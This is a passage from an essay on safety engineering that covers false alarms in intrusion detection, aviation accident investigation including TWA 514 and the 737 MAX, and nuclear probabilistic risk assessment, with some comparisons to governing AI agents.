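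Axelsson groups ten records into one event, so at the higher false positive rate the operator would see about 100 false alarms and two real ones a day. Someone could perhaps check them all, but studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggest that people lose faith in an alarm at a much lower proportion of false warnings, probably even when only half are false. Axelsson thought a security officer would soon ignore the system.

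Axelsson then compared the published performance of real detectors with what the imaginary site needed. The two statistical anomaly detectors with suitable results had false positive rates at least ten times too high. The best signature detector came close to the target in a large test that Lincoln Laboratory ran for DARPA, the US defence research agency. So did two methods that other researchers had trained on traces of system calls. In the DARPA test, however, the signature detectors caught a much smaller share of the attacks that were new to them.

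The model has limits, some of which Axelsson points out. The figures for intrusions were reasonable guesses, not measurements. The model also assumes that an intrusion touches only about ten records, but someone using a stolen account may leave traces in thousands. A detector could then judge a whole day of a user's activity at once. If the site has 24 users and intruders have taken over two accounts, the base rate is 2 in 24, and even a 1% false positive rate would produce only one false alarm every four or five days. But a whole day of someone's work varies more than a single record, so a 1% rate is harder to achieve, and the alarm may come after the damage.

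### Why few organisations used machine learning

By 2010 researchers had published many anomaly detectors that learned normal network traffic from data, but organisations had put very few of them to use. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson tried to explain why by asking what made intrusion detection different from spam filtering, product recommendation and handwriting recognition, where machine learning was doing well.

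Part of their answer is that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its examples than at finding things unlike any of them. A spam filter learns from millions of examples of both spam and legitimate messages. An anomaly detector usually learns from normal traffic alone and has to treat everything else as suspicious. Its examples never cover everything normal, so it flags some normal traffic too.

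The detector also identifies only unusual activity, which need not be harmful. A researcher who copies a large dataset at midnight may look just like a thief. Whether an activity is acceptable often depends on local policy too. File sharing may be normal at a university but forbidden at a bank. If an alarm reports only a statistical deviation, the operator must work out what happened and whether it matters.

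The volume of normal network traffic, the mix of applications and the length of connections can also change greatly within a short time, even on one network. Faulty software regularly produces strange but harmless traffic. Totals over hours or days are steadier, but they can hide a small attack.

Errors matter more in intrusion detection than in the other fields. An online shop loses almost nothing by recommending the wrong book, but each false alarm takes up an expert's time, and a single missed attack can do serious damage. Sommer and Paxson regarded the base-rate problem as part of this difficulty.

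Finally, researchers had no good way to find out whether a detector worked. Real network traffic contains private information, so organisations rarely release it. Many researchers fell back on the simulated data from the DARPA tests of 1998 and 1999, which were already out of date. Axelsson had also questioned those tests because the attacks differed between the training and test data but the background traffic apparently did not. A detector that treated far too narrow a range of traffic as normal could therefore do well in the test and fail badly on a real network.

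Sommer and Paxson advised researchers working on anomaly detection to pick a narrow, well-understood type of attack and to be able to explain why a detector finds it. This is good advice, but following it means giving up much of the original hope of detecting attacks no one has seen before, because someone who designs a detector around a particular threat has to know about that threat beforehand.

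### Written specifications

Specification-based detection removes some of these problems by replacing the learned model of normal behaviour with a written specification of what is permitted. A rare but legitimate action then causes no alarm, provided the specification's writer remembered to allow it. Ko (1995), in *Specification-based Detection for Unix Privileged Programs*, describes specifications based on a program's purpose, the site's security policy and general security principles. Whoever writes them does not need to know the program's flaws, which are often subtle and hard to find.

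Sekar, Gupta and colleagues (2002), in *Specification-based Anomaly Detection*, give a simple example for a gateway, the machine that connects an organisation's network to the internet. When a packet of data arrives from outside, the specification allows three outcomes:

1. If the packet is addressed to the gateway itself, the matter ends there.
2. If it is addressed to a machine inside, the gateway passes it on.
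3. If the gateway does not pass it on within 60 seconds, the wait ends with a timeout.

Writing such a statement for everything that matters is laborious. The specification for TCP, the protocol that manages most connections on the internet, needed more than 40 transitions between states. Sekar and colleagues accept that detailed specifications take a lot of time to write, and that looser ones take less effort but miss more attacks. A strict specification would also reject some legitimate traffic, because different makers interpret the same standard slightly differently, so the researchers deliberately accepted more than the standards allow.

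Uppuluri and Sekar (2001) were more optimistic in *Experiences with specification-based intrusion detection*. They built an effective system "with modest efforts", and it detected known and unknown attacks with very few false positives. These views are probably compatible. Network protocols have published standards, and a program like sendmail has a limited job, so much of the work of deciding what is permitted has already been done. That work has not been done for an open-ended job, such as tidying up a company's systems.

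A specification can also miss attacks in which every step is permitted. An attacker who wants to know which machines exist on a network may send packets to many addresses. Each packet to an unused address ends in a timeout, which the gateway's specification allows. Sekar and colleagues therefore added anomaly detection. Their system learned how often each transition normally occurred and raised an alarm when that frequency jumped, so it could detect the surge of timeouts during such a search without a prior description of the attack.

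On the 1999 DARPA data, this combination detected all 43 attacks within its scope, with an average of 5.5 false alarms a day, among the lowest rates in the evaluation, even compared with signature detectors. The researchers had excluded several kinds of attack that consist of a single harmful packet, because the system recognised anomalies only by repetition. The 43 attacks took place over two weeks, an average of three or four a day. If each raised one alarm, more than half of the alarms were still false, and a real network might have far fewer attacks to find.

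### Recent results

Machine learning is now more common in commercial products, where it supports both signatures and anomaly detection, but false alarms remain a problem. *ConCap* (2025) describes security operations centres, the teams that handle an organisation's alarms, as overwhelmed by them, and reports that industry experts remain sceptical of published results. According to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a measurement at one large centre linked only about 0.01% of daily alerts to true attacks, far below the 2% at which Axelsson expected people to stop caring. Such centres usually collect alerts from many tools, including signature detectors, so anomaly detection is not the only source of false alarms.

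Much current research uses provenance graphs, which record how programs, files and network connections on a computer affected one another. If a browser saves a file and the file then starts a program, the graph links all three. A detector learns what normal graphs look like and flags the parts that differ. The graph gives the detector much more context than a short sequence of system calls would, and the reported scores for many of these detectors are nearly perfect.

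Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Should We Need to Go*, tested five intrusion detectors on data from users of two commercial security services. In one trial, they attacked a Windows machine in a sandbox. A detector called Kairos flagged 42 of the 44 malicious items, along with 2,821 harmless ones, so only about 1.5% of its alarms were correct. Another, Orthrus, raised about three false alarms but on average found only one of the 44. Orthrus still had the best overall score of the five, because that score measures how well a detector ranks malicious items above harmless ones, regardless of where it sets its alarm threshold.

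The same ranking score is the chance that a detector rates a random malicious item as more suspicious than a random harmless one, so guessing would give 50%. On two real attacks, the five detectors averaged 61% and 57%. When Xiao and colleagues trained the detectors on one computer and tested them on another, the average score fell by about 27%. *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026) likewise warns that high accuracy on one dataset does not show that a model will work on a different network.

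Changing habits, already a problem for Denning's profiles, also caused problems for these detectors. In a standard DARPA dataset, over 96% of programs showed previously unseen behaviour in less than a fifth of their log records. On a real computer, this was true of only about 65% of programs, and for about 20% every record showed new behaviour. Where harmless activity changed often, three of the five detectors had false positive rates above 23% with no attack under way. Some of the attackers had also broken in before anyone installed a detector, so the detector could learn their activity as normal.

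The standard datasets may be too easy in another way. Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*, compared learned detectors with a simple method that listed the program names and file locations in the training data and flagged anything not on the list. On four DARPA datasets, the list matched or beat the learned detectors on key measures. The researchers' own more complex model had a clear advantage on only one dataset, which had more complete and varied records. High scores on the others may reflect little more than attackers running programs with unfamiliar names. An attack that used only familiar programs could get past the list entirely.

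Scoring rules can also make a detector look better than it is. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026) re-examined the alarms of ThreaTrace, another provenance detector, under a rule that gives credit for the neighbourhood of an attack in the graph. ThreaTrace's precision looked high under this rule, but few of its actual alarms, which an operator would have to deal with, fell on items labelled as part of the attack.

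Xiao and colleagues traced the false alarms to rare activities, unknown activities and familiar activities whose meaning had changed. Their method cut the false positive rate from about 25% to about 10% and reduced the manual work by two-thirds. But on a computer with 20,000 harmless items, a 10% rate would still produce 2,000 false alarms.

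## Aviation rules written after accidents

Commercial aviation is probably the best evidence that rules written after incidents can work. Investigators study each major accident, and regulators order changes to every aircraft with the same problem. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), which introduced a public database of AI incidents, cites an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970.

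Accidents often result from several faults that nobody had considered together. An investigator with the wreckage and the flight recorders can find the combination without having predicted it, and the fix can protect thousands of aircraft for decades. Investigators also avoid the many false alarms that hampered intrusion detection, because a crash is unmistakably real.

### From an accident to a mandatory fix

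In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aviation. The NTSB testified to the Senate that it does not set operating standards or certify equipment. It can recommend a change, but the FAA decides whether to require it.

Investigators also work separately from anyone who assigns blame. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) notes that, under EU law, nobody may use the information from a major accident investigation to punish individuals or sue companies. Pilots and engineers therefore risk less by telling the truth.

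The FAA has its own process for deciding what to require, which the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) describes. Engineers screen reports of accidents, failed parts and maintenance problems. If a case looks urgent, the FAA issues an emergency airworthiness directive, an order that airlines must follow. Otherwise the engineers may estimate how many fatal accidents the problem would cause over the remaining life of the fleet:

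fleet risk = expected number of occurrences × chance that an occurrence leads to an accident × severity

Severity here is the share of the people on board who would die. Suppose a faulty valve will jam 200 times over the fleet's remaining life, one jam in 1,000 will cause a crash, and each crash will kill everyone on board. The fleet risk is 200 × 0.001 × 1, or 0.2 fatal accidents. According to the newspaper The Columbian, any result above 0.02 requires the FAA to issue at least a directive. No fixed number requires it to ground a fleet, and only the head of the agency can make that decision.

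### The accident record

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, publishes worldwide figures for scheduled flights. ICAO counted four fatal accidents in 2025 among about 38 million flights, or 0.11 per million departures, down from 0.27 in 2024. With so few accidents, the figures swing a great deal from year to year, as its latest report and ICAO (2025) show:

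| Year | Accidents | Accidents per million departures | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 66 | 1.87 | 72 |
| 2024 | 95 | 2.56 | 296 |
| 2025 | 85 | 2.2 | 387 |

A single crash caused 260 of the deaths in 2025. Counts also vary by organization. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, recorded eight fatal accidents in 2025, one more than the year before.

Accident rates are more informative over longer periods. According to *IATA Safety Report Highlights Airport Infrastructure And Ground Handling Risks*, published by AviationPros, IATA's figures show one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025. The rate fell by almost 40% even though flying was already very safe. The 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970 slightly overstates the improvement, because that rate would drop if flights became longer, even if each flight stayed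 just as risky. But longer flights could explain only a small part of the fall.

It is harder to tell how much of the improvement came from investigating accidents and how much from better technology. A crash in 1974 led to changes of both kinds.

### TWA Flight 514

On 1 December 1974, bad weather in Washington forced TWA Flight 514 to divert to Dulles airport, outside the city. A controller cleared the Boeing 727 for its approach while it was 44 nautical miles away, without giving a minimum altitude. The crew took this as permission to descend to 1,800 feet at once. The aircraft hit a mountain about 25 miles from the airport, and all 92 people on board died.

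In its 1975 report, the NTSB traced the crash to a misunderstanding. The crew believed the controller would not clear them for the approach until they were past all obstacles, while the controller believed the crew was navigating for itself and was responsible for avoiding the ground. The map on the approach chart gave a minimum altitude of 3,400 feet for that stretch, but the side view, which covered only the last six miles, showed 1,800 feet. The captain noticed the higher figure on the way down and decided it did not apply.

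About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and landed safely. The crew reported it through an anonymous programme that United had started that year, with a promise not to punish anyone for what they reported. The airline contacted the Dulles tower and warned its own pilots that an approach clearance generally left them responsible for their altitude. TWA's pilots did not receive this warning. The FAA had no formal system for collecting such reports, and witnesses told the NTSB that pilots and controllers kept quiet for fear of punishment.

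But better reporting might not have been enough. The US Air Force and TWA itself had already told the FAA that pilots could misunderstand the phrase "cleared for the approach". The FAA had known about the problem for several years, and the NTSB listed the agency's failure to act on it as a contributing factor.

In 1975 the FAA announced a confidential reporting system and asked NASA to run it. NASA's *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996) explains that the FAA pays for the system and grants immunity, while NASA collects and analyses the reports. Pilots would probably have been less willing to report their mistakes to the agency that regulates them. In its first 20 years the system handled more than 338,000 reports without revealing who had made any of them, and it issued more than 2,500 alerts. One alert concerned confusing taxiway signs at an airport in Louisiana. An airport can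 replace such signs before anyone dies, so a rule written after an incident can still come before the first death. NASA is certain that the system has saved lives, which is very likely true, although nobody can count the crashes it prevented.

### Rules after the crash

Some of the changes after the crash of TWA 514 addressed the specific mistake that led to it. Controllers began to give altitude restrictions with the kind of approach clearance the flight had received, and the format of approach charts became clearer.

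The most important change was a much broader FAA rule that required every airliner to carry a ground proximity warning system by December 1975. The system measures the aircraft's height above the ground by radio and sounds an alarm if the ground is approaching too fast. The alarm sounds whether the crew has misread a chart, misheard a controller or made a mistake that no crew has made before. The rule came from a known type of accident, but it covered the causes without having to list them.

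A warning system that measures only the distance to the ground below cannot detect a mountain ahead. In 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757 flew into high ground near Cali in Colombia although its warning system was working, and only four of the 163 people on board survived. The crash prompted the FAA to issue a rule in 2002 requiring a newer system, which compares the aircraft's satellite position with a map of the terrain and warns the crew earlier.

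The FAA's *Boeing 727-231*, a history of the TWA accident, credits the two systems with helping to cut such crashes from one in every three million flights to fewer than one in every 20 million. Engineers had developed the original system before TWA 514 crashed, but most airliners did not carry it until the FAA required it, so the technology and the investigation both deserve credit. Other improvements, such as more reliable engines, would probably have spread without investigations because airlines benefit directly from them. The investigations therefore deserve a large share of the credit for safer flying, but not all of it.

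### What Boeing assumed about the 737 MAX

The same system of investigators, regulators and directives was in place when two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed less than five months apart, in 2018 and 2019.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push its nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to push the nose back down by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface on the tail. MCAS acted when a sensor showed that the aircraft was meeting the oncoming air at too steep an angle. The MAX had two such sensors, but a high reading from either one could trigger the software. If the pilots corrected the movement and the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

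Boeing considered in advance that MCAS might activate by mistake. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) found that Boeing had rated this hazard as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the problem and correct it with their normal controls. It tested this in a simulator, but only by moving the stabiliser. A failed sensor would also have triggered the stall warning, which shakes the control column, and alerts about airspeed and altitude. Boeing never tested how pilots would cope with all of this at once.

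The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* adds that Boeing had identified false data from a single sensor as a possible failure but had not analysed it, citing engineering judgment. The company also judged repeated activations no worse than one. Yet in 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots react in four seconds. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this test.

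The FAA was poorly placed to catch the mistake. Insurance Journal (2020), summarising the Transportation Department inspector general's findings, reports that the FAA had handed final approval of MCAS back to Boeing. The FAA's certification engineers reviewed the software in detail only after the first crash.

The danger was foreseeable. As early as 2002, a study by the FAA and the industry had called for better ways of predicting pilots' responses. After an Air France crash in 2009, French investigators had found that a series of failure messages did not help the crew work out what was wrong. Boeing knew about the hazard but underestimated it, and a more careful analysis before the aircraft entered service could well have found the problem.

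### Between the two crashes

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. One of the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors was reading about 20 degrees higher than the other, and the flight-control software pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes.

The aircraft had had the same fault on its previous flight. That crew switched off the motor that moves the stabiliser, adjusted it by hand and landed safely. The captain told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude alerts, but the aircraft took off again with the faulty sensor. As at Dulles in 1974, a near miss did not prevent the disaster that followed.

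The FAA diagnosed the problem correctly and quickly. On 7 November it issued an emergency directive that described the symptoms and told pilots to switch off the motor and leave it off. By then it had also decided that Boeing would have to change the design, but it let airlines keep flying the MAX in the meantime.

On 3 December the FAA estimated that, without a software fix, the MAX would have 15.4 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, with more than 2,900 deaths. That number of crashes is 770 times the level that requires a directive. According to the House Transportation Committee, the estimate covered 30 years and assumed that pilots already had the emergency instructions, whereas Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) describes it as covering 45 years and assuming no improvements. Both accounts use an expected fleet of 4,800 aircraft.

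A rough calculation suggests why waiting might still have seemed acceptable. Over 30 years, 4,800 aircraft would fly for 144,000 aircraft-years, so 15.4 crashes would mean about one every 9,400 aircraft-years. Airlines had 387 MAXs by March 2019, and the FAA expected a fix by July. If that many aircraft flew for eight months, the chance of a crash would be roughly 3%, which is very high for aviation but does not make a second crash look imminent.

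The FAA had assumed that only one pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly. But two crews had already faced the fault, and one of them had crashed. If half of all crews failed, the expected number of crashes before July would be 50 times higher, about 1.4. Two flights are a tiny sample, and the fault came to light only because one of them crashed. Even so, they should have cast serious doubt on the one-in-100 figure.

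Boeing told American Airlines pilots in late November that a fix might take about six weeks, but later set a target of 12 April. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed, killing all 157 people on board. The flight data suggest that the crew switched off the motor, as the directive instructed. But the nose was already so far down that they had to keep pulling hard on the controls. The motor was apparently on again shortly before the crash, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

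The emergency rule therefore depended on much the same assumption as Boeing's original analysis, that pilots would recognise the fault and deal with it in time. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's top safety official, defended this to the committee's staff by saying that pilots are part of the system and that aircraft designers rely on them. In February 2019 Bahrami and other FAA officials had told two members of Congress that the Lion Air crash was a "one-off".

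The failure to react was separate from the failure of foresight. Within days, the FAA knew from the investigation that the design had to change, but it chose to rely on pilots until the new software was ready instead of grounding the fleet. Grounding, like an access limit, would have prevented the second crash even if the diagnosis had been wrong. But it would have been very expensive for Boeing and the airlines, which makes regulators reluctant to act on a single accident.

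According to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020), the agency grounded the aircraft on 13 March 2019 and later identified seven safety issues that had contributed to the crashes. Boeing's new software uses two flight control computers at the same time. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers of other airliners also check how pilots would respond to several alerts at once. If the FAA enforces this recommendation properly, it will protect pilots from many faults unrelated to MCAS, the flight control software involved in the crashes.

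### Whether the method suits AI agents

Airliners do much the same thing on every flight, so a lesson from one crash usually applies to many other aircraft. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* contrasts this with AI, which people can use in almost any setting, so a database of AI incidents keeps receiving new kinds of failure. AI agents do have one advantage, which is that many copies of one model can run at once and a developer may be able to search all their records for the same fault. But a rule about how agents use databases will do little to prevent failures in an agent that books travel.

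Aircraft designs also change slowly. The FAA can estimate risks over 30 years because airlines will still be flying similar aircraft, whereas AI developers replace their models every few months. A rule that depends on how one model behaves may soon be useless, but a limit on which data an agent can delete should remain useful for any model. Fast change also has a benefit, because a developer that runs a model on its own servers can correct it for every customer at once. Boeing, by contrast, had not finished its software fix more than four months after the Lion Air crash.

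Open investigation is the condition that AI has so far met least well. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that AI incident databases cover many industries and lack aviation's specialist investigators. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that aviation depends on keeping airlines, regulators and investigators separate, because otherwise companies tend to suppress incident reports or regulators politicise them. The 737 MAX case supports this, since the FAA had left much of the approval to Boeing. Open investigation is also the easiest of the four conditions to change, because governments could set up independent investigators for AI and give them access to companies' records.

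Finally, aviation can learn from accidents because each one does limited harm. A crash may kill hundreds of people, but the industry and the public survive to use the lesson. Most agent incidents so far have been much less serious than a plane crash, but the harm an agent can do has no built-in limit like the number of seats on an aircraft, and a flaw in one model is present in every copy. Limiting an agent's access can restrict the damage and make it safer to learn from mistakes. If one failure could do irreparable harm, a rule written afterwards would come too late. Near misses might give some warning, but TWA 514 and Lion Air 610 both crashed after another crew had survived the same problem.

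## Nuclear power and the analysis of accidents that had not happened

Nuclear engineers tried to work out in advance how a reactor might fail. They could not wait to learn from accidents, as the aviation industry had, because a single one might contaminate a whole region. US regulators first gave designers a fixed list of accidents that every plant had to survive. In the 1970s, analysts began to estimate the probabilities of a much wider range of failures. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 tested both methods.

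### A fixed list of accidents

In the late 1940s nobody knew how to show that a reactor was safe, so a committee advising the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), then the US regulator, proposed keeping people away from it. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, gives the committee's formula, in which *P* is the reactor's power in kilowatts:

distance in miles = 0.01 × √*P*

A 250-megawatt reactor at the Hanford weapons site needed five miles of empty land around it. A modern reactor producing 3,000 megawatts of heat would need about 17 miles. Distance protects people however the reactor fails, as an access limit does with an AI agent. But even the remote Hanford site did not have enough land, so the committee had to look for another form of protection.

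The AEC relied instead on what engineers now call design-basis accidents. A designer had to assume that certain accidents would begin and then provide safety features to deal with them. The list included the loss of electricity from outside the plant, the ejection of a control rod, the stoppage of a main coolant pump and the rupture of a large coolant pipe. Engineers left out meteor strikes because they did not consider them credible. They chose what to include by judgement, without calculating probabilities.

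The large pipe break received the most attention. A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down and can melt if it loses its cooling water. When a large pipe breaks, the water escapes and the pressure drops, so the plant needs pumps that deliver a lot of water at low pressure. A plant that can cope with the largest leak cannot necessarily cope with a smaller one, because a small leak leaves the pressure high and low-pressure pumps cannot force water in against it. The plant then needs different pumps, and its operators have to recognise a different kind of accident.

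A list like this has a clear advantage over rules written after incidents because it can cover a pipe break before one happens. Its main weakness was that it drew attention to the largest accidents rather than the most likely ones.

### Calculating the chance of an accident

In the mid-1960s an AEC contractor estimated the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident at between 1 in 10⁸ and 1 in 10¹⁶ per year. At the lower probability, a reactor would run for an average of about 700,000 times the age of the universe before having one. The AEC realised that the estimates were far too optimistic, and attributed much of the error to failures with a shared cause.

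In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to try again. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes how Rasmussen persuaded Stephen Hanauer, an AEC adviser who still wondered whether they dared to start. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had replaced the AEC as regulator, published the resulting *Reactor Safety Study* in 1975. Engineers usually call it WASH-1400.

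WASH-1400 was the first full probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear power. Such an assessment asks what can go wrong, how likely it is and what the consequences would be. It uses event trees, which start with something going wrong, such as a leak, and branch wherever a safety system or a person can either succeed or fail. If the path to an accident involves failures *A* and *B*, then

frequency of the accident = frequency of the starting event × P(*A*) × P(*B* | *A*)

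where P(*B* | *A*) is the chance of *B* once *A* has happened.

In a hypothetical reactor, a relief valve sticks open once in 100 years and lets water escape. Operators can stop the leak by closing a block valve, but one time in ten they don't close it in time. Either of two pumps can then keep the fuel under water, and the chance that neither works is 1 in 10,000.

| Operators close the block valve | Pumps supply water | Result | Frequency per year |
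|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (0.9) | Not needed | Leak stops | 0.009 |
| No (0.1) | Yes (0.9999) | Fuel stays covered | 0.0009999 |
| No (0.1) | No (0.0001) | Core damage | 0.0000001 |

The frequency of core damage is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.0001, or once in ten million years of operation.

The figure for the pumps comes from a fault tree, which works backwards from a failure to its causes. It joins causes with "and" if all of them must occur, and with "or" if one is enough. Here the water supply fails only if both pumps fail. If each pump fails one time in 100, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000.

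Pumps in the same plant are rarely that independent. Bartel gives the example of two pumps that fail because someone maintained both incorrectly. If one in ten of each pump's failures comes from a mistake that disables both, the chance of losing both is 0.001 from shared mistakes plus 0.009 × 0.009 from separate faults, or about 0.0011. Core damage becomes nearly 11 times more likely, although each pump is as reliable as before.

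A single fire at the Browns Ferry plant in March 1975 affected more than 1,600 electrical cables, 628 of them important to safety, and left the operators unable to monitor the plant normally.

### Doubts about the numbers

WASH-1400 found that accidents were more likely than experts had expected but that most would do less harm. It also found that small leaks were much more important than people had thought, and large pipe breaks less important.

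The public heard more about the probabilities. In 1974 the head of the AEC, Dixy Lee Ray, compared the likelihood of a major accident to that of drawing four of a kind twice in poker. Unlike poker odds, which anyone can calculate exactly, the accident estimates depended on sparse data about equipment and people.

The NRC asked seven experts, led by the physicist Hal Lewis, to review the study. In 1978 they endorsed its methods but criticised its executive summary for overstating what the results could show. The study covered only two reactors, dealt poorly with earthquakes, fires and human error, and greatly underestimated its uncertainties. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and warned against using the absolute risk figures uncritically.

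The criticism of the figures was fair, but a study can be badly wrong about how often accidents will happen and still identify the ones that deserve more attention. Two months later, WASH-1400 "was rescued by a major reactor accident", according to the NRC's short history.

### Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, pumps failed in the secondary cooling system of Unit 2 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The backup pumps did not work either. The reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure but failed to close, so the reactor began to lose cooling water.

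The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, which reported that October, found that a light in the control room misled the operators. It showed that the valve had received a signal to close, not that it had closed. High-pressure pumps came on automatically to replace the lost water. But the water level was high in the pressuriser, a tank that regulates the pressure, and the operators feared that the system was filling up completely. They cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The leak continued for more than two hours, and part of the core melted. The Commission found that the core would have survived, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the pumps alone.

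The event tree for the invented reactor treats closing the block valve and running the pumps as separate steps. At Three Mile Island, the operators failed at both because of one misunderstanding. If half of the crews who overlooked the leak also cut back the pumps, the frequency of core damage in the example would be 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.5 per year, or once in 2,000 years. That frequency is 5,000 times the original estimate.

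The design-basis approach had done little to prepare the operators. The NRC had focused on large breaks, and the plant's emergency procedure for a stuck relief valve did not explain that coolant would keep escaping until someone closed the block valve. The NRC had also agreed that hydrogen would take weeks to become a problem after a large break. In this smaller accident, enough hydrogen burned or exploded within ten hours to raise the pressure in the containment building by 28 pounds per square inch.

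The plant's physical barriers did much better. About 7.5 million curies of radioactive iodine stayed in the reactor's cooling system, and no more than 17 curies reached the environment.

WASH-1400 had come closer to anticipating the accident. It had shown that small leaks were much more likely than large breaks and could be just as serious. The President's Commission concluded from the study's figures that the industry should have expected such an accident within the 400 reactor-years US plants had already operated. But WASH-1400 had not identified the exact sequence, in which operators misread the situation and cut back the pumps they needed. As Bartel points out, it had also studied a pressurised-water reactor of a different design.

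### The warning from Davis-Besse

The same sequence had already happened in September 1977 at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant whose reactor, like Three Mile Island's, was made by Babcock & Wilcox. A relief valve stuck open, the pressuriser level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators wrongly interfered with the emergency pumps. The event did no serious harm because the reactor was running at only 9% power and someone closed the block valve after about 20 minutes.

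Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC both investigated. One of the company's engineers warned in a memorandum that, had the plant been at full power, it was quite possible, "perhaps" even probable, that the fuel would have become uncovered. An NRC official and an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company, also recognised the danger. Neither Babcock & Wilcox nor the NRC told other plants what their operators should do. Relief valves stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants before the Three Mile Island accident.

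A lack of foresight was therefore not the main cause of the accident. WASH-1400 had described this kind of accident, and several people had worked out from Davis-Besse how operators might make it worse, but nobody turned their findings into instructions for the crews who needed them. Similarly, the pilots of TWA 514 never received another airline's warning before their crash.

A simple rule against cutting back the pumps while the pressure was falling, written after Davis-Besse, would very probably have prevented the meltdown. It might well have helped more than WASH-1400's probabilities, because it would have given the operators an instruction to follow. Forecasts can also go unused for years. WASH-1400 identified a complete loss of electrical power as an important danger in 1975, but the NRC did not issue a rule about it until 1988.

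### Scoring near misses

After Three Mile Island the NRC set up a programme that combines forecasting with learning from events, as Lewis's group had recommended. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes how analysts enter the failures from a real event into a risk model of the plant where it happened, then calculate the probability that further failures would have led to core damage. If equipment was out of order but nothing else went wrong, they calculate how much this raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. An event generally counts as a precursor if the probability is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000.

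Suppose the relief valve at the invented reactor sticks open and the operators don't close the block valve in time, but the pumps work. If the model assumes the pumps fail independently, the event scores 0.0001. Allowing for shared maintenance mistakes raises the score to about 0.0011, which makes the event significant. If half of such crews would have cut back the pumps, the score is 0.5. The same near miss can therefore look harmless if the model leaves out a connection between failures.

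The real list of significant precursors includes Davis-Besse again. In 1985 the plant lost its main feedwater supply, an operator's mistake cut off the emergency supply, and a relief valve failed to close properly. The NRC gives this event a score of 1 in 100. A relief valve also stuck open at Turkey Point, in Florida, in 1986. In both cases someone closed the block valve, which suggests that operators had learned from Three Mile Island.

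The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) covers 165 event reports from that year and identifies ten precursors. There were 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, the lowest total for any ten-year period since the programme began. Two of them account for about 65% of the total risk, so scoring events by severity gives a very different picture from counting them. The NRC also reports no new ways for components to fail, as one would hope in an industry that changes slowly.

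### Accidents missing from the model

A risk assessment adds up the frequencies of all the accident paths it includes:

*F* = *f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₙ

Leaving out an accident path makes the estimate of total risk too low. Wider error margins around the listed paths do not correct this, because they describe uncertainty only about the accidents the analysts thought to include.

In March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck Japan. The Fukushima Daiichi plant had emergency power after the earthquake, and the operators followed their procedures. Then an unusually large tsunami arrived, the emergency power began to fail, and three reactor cores melted.

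Leaving one hazard out of an analysis can make the estimated risk far too low. Suppose, for illustration, that a plant loses outside power once in 20 years and has two backup generators, each of which fails one time in 100. If the failures are independent, the plant loses all power once in 200,000 years. If a tsunami that disables the outside power and both generators also comes once in 1,000 years, the plant loses all power about 200 times as often, and better data about the generators would not have revealed this.

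Robert Budnitz, who had served on Lewis's review group, said 40 years after WASH-1400 that it had captured every important accident sequence. His claim may be fair for failures that start inside a plant running at full power, which the study was about, but it is much too generous if it includes earthquakes and floods. Later studies covered these, and the NRC analysed such events in 1990, so people could have imagined the danger at Fukushima before the accident.

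Analysts have also been slow to add other hazards. The NRC finished adding earthquakes to all its plant models in 2017 and began considering high winds in its scores in 2020. In 2024 most of the models still did not include fires or floods that start inside the plant. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, objected more broadly in an older report that risk studies counted only damage to the reactor core, although used fuel in storage pools is also dangerous. Defining harm too narrowly can leave a list of accidents incomplete.

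### Unsafe control actions

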